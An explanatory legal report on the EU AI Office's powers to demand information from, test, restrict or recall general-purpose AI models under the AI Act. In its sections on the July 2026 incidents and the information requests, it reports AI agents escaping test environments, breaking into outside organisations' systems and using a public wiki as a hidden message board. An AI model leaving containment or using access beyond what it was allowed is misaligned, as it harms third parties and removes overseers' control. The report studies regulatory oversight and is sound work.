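# The EU AI Office's powers to order mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of general-purpose AI models

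## What are these powers, and what rules do they enforce?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models on which companies build those products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that chapter. The Commission can demand documents from model developers, test the models itself, request corrective steps up to taking a model off the market, and fine developers that break the rules or refuse to cooperate.

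### The models and the companies

Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. Under the definition in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Large language models, which can both draft contracts and debug code, are an obvious example. The Commission explains in its public answers on the Act that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, and that the law treats the two separately.

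"A wide range" is vague, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. (A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for decimals.) The rule has exceptions. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech does not count, because it does only one task. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

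Some general-purpose models carry heavier duties because they present systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products that contain them. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

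Systemic risk can't be measured directly from a model, so the law starts from a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. If that amount exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in the class. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that it does not take "most advanced" to mean any fixed level of capability, so the standard changes as the field advances.

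The duties fall on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes access through a programming interface or a cloud service as well as downloads.

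### What providers must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 53*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, places four main duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open to everyone, are exempt from the first two duties unless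 the model carries systemic risk. The four duties concern documentation and disclosure, and none requires a provider to make its model safe.

Article 55 adds safety duties to those above, but only for providers of systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the duty to report incidents broadly,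 including the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out.

The provider does all of this work itself. It chooses the tests, within what the "state of the art" allows, runs them, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model. No authority approves a model before release, but the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations. Because companies set aside computing power long before they use it, the Commission expects some of these notices before training begins.

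Engineers who have to act on words like "adequate" and "state of the art" still need to know which tests to run, and the Code of Practice exists largely for them. Independent experts drew up this voluntary document, dated 10 July 2025, in consultation with companies and other interested parties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories. Meta was the most prominent non-signatory in May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis by a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School.

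Signing the Code simplifies a provider's dealings with the Commission but does not settle whether it has obeyed the law. The Commission will focus on checking that signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. It has also warned non-signatories that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter.

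A company could in principle follow the Code and still fall short of Article 55, because adherence to the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is a stopgap until harmonised European standards exist. Complying with one of those standards will create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

### Who enforces the rules

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and enforce Chapter V. A national authority that is concerned about a model can ask the Commission to investigate, but it cannot bring its own case under this chapter. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, lawmakers centralized enforcement to make the best use of expertise pooled at EU level. Christoph also sees a practical gain, arguing that reliance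 on national authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of staff, has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

The Commission does this job through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. Under Article 3, the Office is a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office is to be read as a reference to the Commission. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as having sole authority over the rules for these models and notes that the Commission runs it. People use the two names almost interchangeably. When they do distinguish them, "AI Office" tends to mean the staff who read the documents and talk to the companies, and "Commission" the institution that takes the decisions. The Act also uses both names. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission requests measures from a provider,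 while the AI Office may hold a dialogue with the provider beforehand.

Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, with extra time until August 2027 for models already on the market by then, but the Commission could take no enforcement action until 2 August 2026. The Commission says that in the year before it could enforce the duties, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate risk. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, reported in August 2026 that the Office still prefers to start with these dialogues and may use its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns.

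### Control before release and control after it

A regulator can require a risky product to meet a standard before it is first sold, as with medicines, or step in after release when something looks wrong. The AI Act uses both approaches. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, such as one that police or border guards use, the provider must comply with the Act's requirements and demonstrate this through a conformity assessment. (EU lawmakers have postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as Wilson Sonsini notes.) For general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, official control comes after release.

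The provider's duties start before release. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main training phase, in which the model acquires its general abilities. It expects the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk from then on, with more thorough work before key decisions. The AI Office also encourages providers to cooperate informally during training. A provider that has skipped a serious assessment by release day is therefore already breaking the law. But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to review and approve the assessment.

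Some people who work on AI risk support affirmative safety, the principle that a developer must show that its model is safe enough before it may proceed. A regulator applying this principle would hold a model back until doubts about its safety were resolved. Article 55 partly meets this principle, because it requires the provider to assess the model. But the provider can release the model based on its own assessment, and the Commission must act on any doubts it has to hold the model back.

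### The powers, from mildest to most severe

Six articles govern how the Commission acts when it has doubts about a general-purpose AI model. The 2025 guidelines outline the first two. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal briefing by Christoph and Mondaq, describes when the Commission may use Articles 91 and 92. Article 93 and the European Commission's text of *Article 101* set out the conditions for using the last two.

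| Article | Power | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring of compliance, including adherence to the Code of Practice | None needed; companies that build on a model may also complain | AI Office |
| 90 | Qualified alert: a reasoned warning about a model | The scientific panel has grounds for concern, for example that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which warns the AI Office |
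| 91 | Request for information: a formal demand for documents or answers | The Commission wants to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55 | Commission |
| 92 | Evaluation: tests of the model, with access to it | Information from Article 91 falls short, or the panel has issued a qualified alert about systemic risk | AI Office, or independent experts it appoints |
| 93 | Measures: compliance steps, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Commission, after an optional dialogue that the AI Office opens |
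| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider, intentionally or negligently, broke the rules, failed to answer properly, refused access or ignored a measure | Commission |

These powers are listed only roughly in order of severity. Articles 89 and 90 put no pressure on a provider by themselves; compulsion begins with Article 91. Fines come last, but a provider can be fined for a failure at any step from Article 91 onwards, including a misleading answer to a request for information. A fine also isn't obviously worse for a provider than a recall. A company with few European customers might rather lose the EU market than pay 3% of its worldwide revenue, while a company with many might prefer the fine.

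The Commission started using the powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026; "GPAI" means general-purpose AI), dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

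The Commission can take the action Regnier described after a provider has judged a model acceptable and released it. Does the prospect of such action make a developer's own safety assessment credible, or does the Commission still have to find the danger itself?

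## Which models and companies do the powers reach?

The Commission can use its powers only on models that Chapter V covers, which may leave out some risky ones. Coverage depends on where and when a company released a model, and on what the model can do. Coverage is least settled for models that a company tests or uses internally but has not released.

### Release on the EU market

Chapter V applies to providers that place a model on the market. Under Article 3(10), a provider makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The number of customers does not matter. On the ordinary reading, a provider that licenses a model to only one bank, in Frankfurt, has placed it on the EU market.

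As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established, so it matters a good deal to American companies. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its duties, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. The Office therefore has a contact in the EU, although the provider's engineers, model weights and most of its money may be elsewhere.

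A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model out of the EU. If the developer clearly rules out distribution and use there, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, and the duties fall on it instead.

### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, so the Commission has few grounds to act against them over those models in the first year of enforcement. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, so going by the release date alone, the extension does not cover it.

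Other cases are less clear, because companies keep training their models after release. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model's life. A provider could therefore release a model in June 2025, train it much further in 2026, and argue that it still has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission might reply that a far more capable version is a new model, but its own guidelines would make that harder to argue.

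### Open weights and modified models

Publishing a model's weights does not put the model beyond the Commission's reach. Besides the documentation exemption, open release spares the provider of a model without systemic risk the need for an authorised representative. The Commission also reads "free and open-source" strictly. Under its guidelines, a licence that allows only research use does not qualify, and neither does one that restricts companies above a certain number of users. (Whether anyone can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

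Once a model's weights are public, other people can modify it, usually by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). The European Commission says in its public answers that they become providers themselves only in exceptional cases. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, which is itself a frontier-scale training run. Even then, the new provider is responsible only for the modification.

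The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to stop it refusing harmful requests may need only a tiny fraction of the original computation. That person would not be a provider, so the Commission could use its Chapter V powers only against the company that released the original model.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

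A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways.

Most models will enter the systemic-risk class by passing the threshold of 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk in its notification to the Commission by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not present such risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class.

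The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, including when the provider failed to notify it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, input and output types, benchmark results and number of users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only on new grounds.

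Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the scheme targets the wrong models. They argue that a computation threshold can miss a small model that hospitals or power grids depend on, and catch a huge one that hardly anyone uses. They also object to the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because ordinary models can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination.

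Designation partly addresses this, since the Commission can consider a model's number of users as well as its training computation. It does not address the complaint about the definition, because a designated model must still have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria without a new law, but not the definition.

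### ESM3, a risky model that may escape classification

A model must be general-purpose before it can be placed in the systemic-risk class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, a biological model, meets this condition.

ESM3 is a family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's description, such as a stretch of its sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins, including for medicine. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, has published the weights of the smallest version and offers the two larger ones only through an interface with safety filters.

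Qureshi and colleagues compared the model's abilities with the seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack, and judged that it could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and did not test it. Researchers disagree about the underlying danger. Peppin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

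There are arguments for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general, and the open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a general-purpose model can generate language, images or video, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

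It is also unclear whether the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, reaches the Commission's training computation threshold for general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues report that this version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. But Hayes and colleagues, who built ESM3, gave that figure for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). The smallest version must have taken much less and may not reach the threshold.

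A model that handles only biological sequences is likely not general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model, which it must be before it can be designated as posing systemic risk. Lawmakers seem to have had such models in mind, though, because Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that can count towards designation.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 anyway, by reading "general" to include generality within a single field, and then to revise the guidelines to match. The guidelines allow case-by-case decisions, but I would expect a provider in that position to cite them against the Commission in court, so revising them first looks safer. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

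### Models that a company keeps to itself

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. He is particularly concerned about companies using internal models to build the next, more capable model.

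The argument that the Act doesn't cover models kept inside a company is straightforward. The duties in Chapter V start when a provider places a model on the market, and nobody outside the company has these models. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. The Act also covers providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying them for their own use in the EU, but Article 2(1)(a) does not extend that wording to models.

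Pistillo sees two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company's use of a model in its own business. He finds some support for this reading in other EU product law, but doubts it because it would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

He finds an argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system, and puts the system into service, has also placed the model on the market. Engineers have to connect a model to tools, code and computing power before it is much use inside a company, and doing so turns it into an AI system. So when a company starts using its newest model internally, the model would usually be covered.

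Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if it is used in a process that is essential to such a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. I think that sentence is the best support in the Act for covering a frontier model that its developer uses only internally.

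This argument has two weaknesses. First, recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles, and the articles tie the duties to the market. Second, the system has to be in service in the EU, and it is hard to see how that condition is met if a company's only users of a model are its staff in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that access for staff in an EU office could be enough, but he accepts that nobody yet knows how courts will read "in the Union".

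Even on his reading, the Act covers a model only once the company puts it to use. He thinks testing before that point is arguably outside the Act. This leaves the least protection when the company knows least about what the model can do.

Once a company releases a model in the EU, the Commission can ask what the company did during testing many months before. The provider's duty to assess systemic risk goes back to the main training run, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. But if the provider shelves the model because testing went badly, the Commission cannot ask on the basis of a release.

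### The July 2026 incidents

Two disclosures in July 2026 made this a practical problem. In mid-July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Boursorama (2026) reported that two OpenAI models were behind the attack. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

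Opus 4.7 is probably within the Commission's reach, because Pistillo lists it among the models that Anthropic used internally and then released. If Anthropic offers it in the EU, the Commission can examine how the company tested it, including before release. The same applies to Mythos 5 if any customer in the EU has had access, even under a restricted programme. The Commission's reach over the two OpenAI models also depends on whether OpenAI has released them in the EU.

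It is less clear whether the powers reach the internal Anthropic model. If Anthropic was only testing it, Article 2(8) probably exempts it. If staff were also using it for their work, Pistillo's argument from Recital 97 applies, subject to the doubts about geography. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real targets. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and neither company had planned for the agents to do this.

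All the break-ins happened before the Commission could enforce the providers' duties, but it can now look into them as evidence of whether a provider's current risk assessment is good enough.

On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission was in close contact with both companies and took the matter very seriously, but he gave no details, according to Boursorama. A few days earlier Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, had written that the aim was for AI in Europe to be safe and transparent in its design, launch and use. This implies that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, which is a fair summary of the law for a model that reaches the EU market but goes further than the articles clearly allow if the model never does.

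### AI systems built on a provider's own model

Shortly before the powers over models took effect, lawmakers expanded the AI Office's authority over finished products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, gives the Office exclusive authority over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or another company in the same group also developed the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, which would include the chatbot Grok on X. National authorities remain in charge of some exceptions, such as systems used in law enforcement or the courts.

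The Office has powers over these systems that Chapter V does not give the Commission over models. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover until the company complies. Some high-risk systems must also pass an independent test, arranged by the Commission, before release. The articles on models, including those on classification, safety duties, supervision and fines, keep their old text, except for one change in Chapter V to how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

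The Office could use its authority over AI systems to investigate some models that companies keep to themselves. An internal agent that staff use in an EU office is an AI system, and the company that built it probably built the model too, which would let the Office investigate. But it might not find much to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and that an AI agent isn't high-risk just because it is capable. An agent that helps to write code or run experiments for its own developer probably wouldn't be high-risk, and the high-risk rules have been postponed and don't apply yet.

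## How does the Commission find out that something may be wrong?

The Commission's powers over a model are of little use until it has a reason to look at that model. The EU does not approve models before release, so the Commission has to learn of problems in some other way, usually from the provider. This is awkward because the Commission most needs to check the provider's own judgement that its model is safe enough. The Commission can also learn of problems through some routes that bypass the provider.

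| Route | Who supplies the information | Does it depend on the provider's own account? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model will cross the computation threshold | Provider | Yes |
| Technical compliance dialogue | Provider | Yes, and the provider chooses what to bring up |
| Serious incident report (Article 55) | Provider | Yes, and only if the provider has noticed the incident |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Provider, on demand | Yes, but a false answer can bring a fine |
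| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | No, though the panel needs the Commission's help to get internal documents |
| Complaint (Article 89) | Company that builds on the model | No |
| Whistleblower tool | Someone who works for or with the provider | No |
| News reports and outside research | Anyone | No |

### What providers report on their own

The AI Office still prefers technical compliance dialogues to formal demands. Before August 2026, the European Commission said it would, if anything, intensify these dialogues once it could enforce the rules. A company may well speak more freely in them than in a letter its lawyers have checked. But it also decides what to mention, and leaving something out of a conversation does not expose it to the fine for an incomplete answer under Article 91.

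Incident reports are compulsory, and the system seemed to work at first. On 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Commission officials told reporters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

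By September the record looked less consistent. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen thinks the date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report without undue delay, and The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the public confirmation. On 11 September researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes code for the Ruby programming language.

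In November, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said it did not know how many incidents there had been or which had taken place in Europe, and that it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

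A company's failure to detect a model's escape is harder to fix than concealment. The threat of a fine may stop a company from hiding an incident, but no company can report an escape that its monitoring missed. The Commission could try to show that the monitoring was inadequate, but it would first have to learn about the escape from someone else.

### What the Commission can demand under Article 91

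The Commission can go beyond conversation with a provider and demand information. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to draw up, such as its technical file and records of adversarial testing, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The provider may therefore have to write something new, such as an explanation of why it judged a risk acceptable.

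The Commission can request information under Article 91 without suspecting a problem, which makes this power much easier to use than the power to test a model. The information must be necessary for assessing compliance, though, so a question about a company's pricing plans would probably go too far.

Article 91 requires only the provider to answer the Commission's requests for information. It gives the Commission no power over the provider's outside evaluators, its cloud supplier or the companies that its AI agents broke into, although any of them might help voluntarily. The provider can hand over only what it knows or has written down. If it never tested whether its model could help someone design a pathogen, it can truthfully say so. The Commission would then learn nothing about the danger itself, though the answer might help prove that the provider had neglected its duty to assess it.

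Before it sends a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Article 91 gives the provider no right to a dialogue and does not specify how long one should last or what it should cover. Staff would most likely use it to find out which documents exist, and what the company calls them, before drafting their questions. The structured dialogue is a step towards a particular request, whereas the technical compliance dialogues are ongoing and need not lead to further action.

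The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and point out the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider can check each question against the stated purpose and has a ground for objecting to any that fall outside it. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for answering.

The provider or its representative must then supply the information. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from the people authorised by law or by the company's statutes to represent it, usually its directors or senior officers. An authorised lawyer can answer for a client, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

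These rules make it clear whom to hold responsible, but they also mean the Commission rarely hears directly from the engineers who ran the tests. Mondaq sensibly advises companies to review every answer thoroughly in-house before sending it, which will tend to make the replies guarded. The Office's power to question staff covers AI systems but not models.

The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, but it has no power to question a provider directly. It must substantiate its reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include warning the AI Office about systemic risks and advising it on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Even then, the Commission "may" send the request but does not have to.

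### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 to request information from AI companies in the last week of August. Sources date the requests to either 24 or 29 August, but only the earlier date fits the evidence. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mätzler, who gives 24 August, is also well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The later date was a Saturday and probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen wrote that weekend. The Commission made a public statement on 1 September.

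The requests dealt with two subjects. One was safety and security at the developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an account of these questions by Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

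These are useful questions to ask a company that assesses its own risks. A provider can describe its safety process at length without mentioning that outside testers had only a few days with the model, or that it ignored their advice. The question about recommendations is especially useful because a truthful answer would show whether outside criticism changed anything.

Virkkunen overstated the law when she told the journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which allows exceptions, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff can do the testing adequately.

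The other subject was training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked them for the summaries and for details of how they comply with EU copyright law. The Commission can spot a missing summary without a tip-off, because the summary has to be public.

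Press reports, including Borak's and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, often give 30 as the figure for all the requests. If Mondaq and Nemko Digital are right, it covers only the copyright requests, and nobody outside the Commission knows how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The two groups may also overlap, since Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

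The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. Borak reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by the time it published. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites a report by Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

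If that was the selection rule, it rewards companies for talking to the Office by reserving formal letters for those that don't. But the companies in closest contact probably include those with the most capable models, so the Commission would be relying on informal answers where a false statement could do the most harm.

The Commission may have reached a similar view. On 9 October Virkkunen told a group of European news agencies that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German agency dpa. A month later, she told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

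### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Accounts differ on when the Commission first formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the requests already concerned the break-ins, and that the Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, which are the subjects of the August letters. The detailed questions about incidents seem to have come on 6 November, the date she gave in Lisbon.

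The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, meaning that it had escaped the environment the company meant to keep it in. It also asked whether each case had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, adds that the scientific panel contributed questions.

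The Commission's legal basis for these questions is open to dispute because the break-ins happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another AFP report, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, includes both positions. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would start to apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

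That rule is hard to find in the text, which ties the duties to the market. The Commission has a stronger case if it treats the escapes as evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic assess the models they already sell. Information about an escape is then necessary for assessing compliance with a duty that undoubtedly applies. A company could still object if the Commission asked about an incident unconnected to any model on sale in Europe.

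Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that an investigation was possible later, which suggests that Punto Informatico was premature in describing the requests as the opening of an investigation. As of early December 2026, requests for information were the only formal power over models that the Commission was publicly known to have used.

Its officials have been bolder in public. On 11 September, when Regnier raised the possibility of a recall, he also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In the October interview, Virkkunen acknowledged that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear risk that companies under competitive pressure would release undertested products.

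Such remarks have no legal force, but customers and investors pay attention to them. They may also raise expectations that the AI Office will struggle to meet. The Office employed around 125 people in October 2026, according to AFP, and has to read the answers from more than 30 companies on top of its other work. Benifei called for more resources and technical staff, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said the Office needed far more people and expertise.

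### Must a company answer a "simple" request?

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". To an EU lawyer, that title suggests that the recipient may decline to answer.

The Commission finds out through the information that the AI Office gathers about the AI systems it supervises. Mondaq explains that the Office can request information in two ways. If it sends a simple request, the company need not reply, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Office makes the request by decision, the company must reply, and the Commission can also fine it for an incomplete reply. EU competition law has long made the same distinction.

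Article 91, which governs requests for information about models, provides for only one kind of request. Under Article 91(5) the provider "shall supply the information requested", and "shall" creates a duty in EU legislation. The request must also warn of a fine for an incomplete answer, a penalty that Mondaq associates with requests by decision and not with simple requests. Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request at all. Lawmakers did not change Article 91 when they amended the Act in July 2026.

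So a provider that received one of the August letters almost certainly had to answer it, whatever its title, because officials cannot make a duty in a regulation optional by changing a letter's heading. The Commission does not seem to have intended that, since the dpa report describes the requests as binding. The Office has not publicly explained the wording, but a likely explanation is that it used the same template for models and systems.

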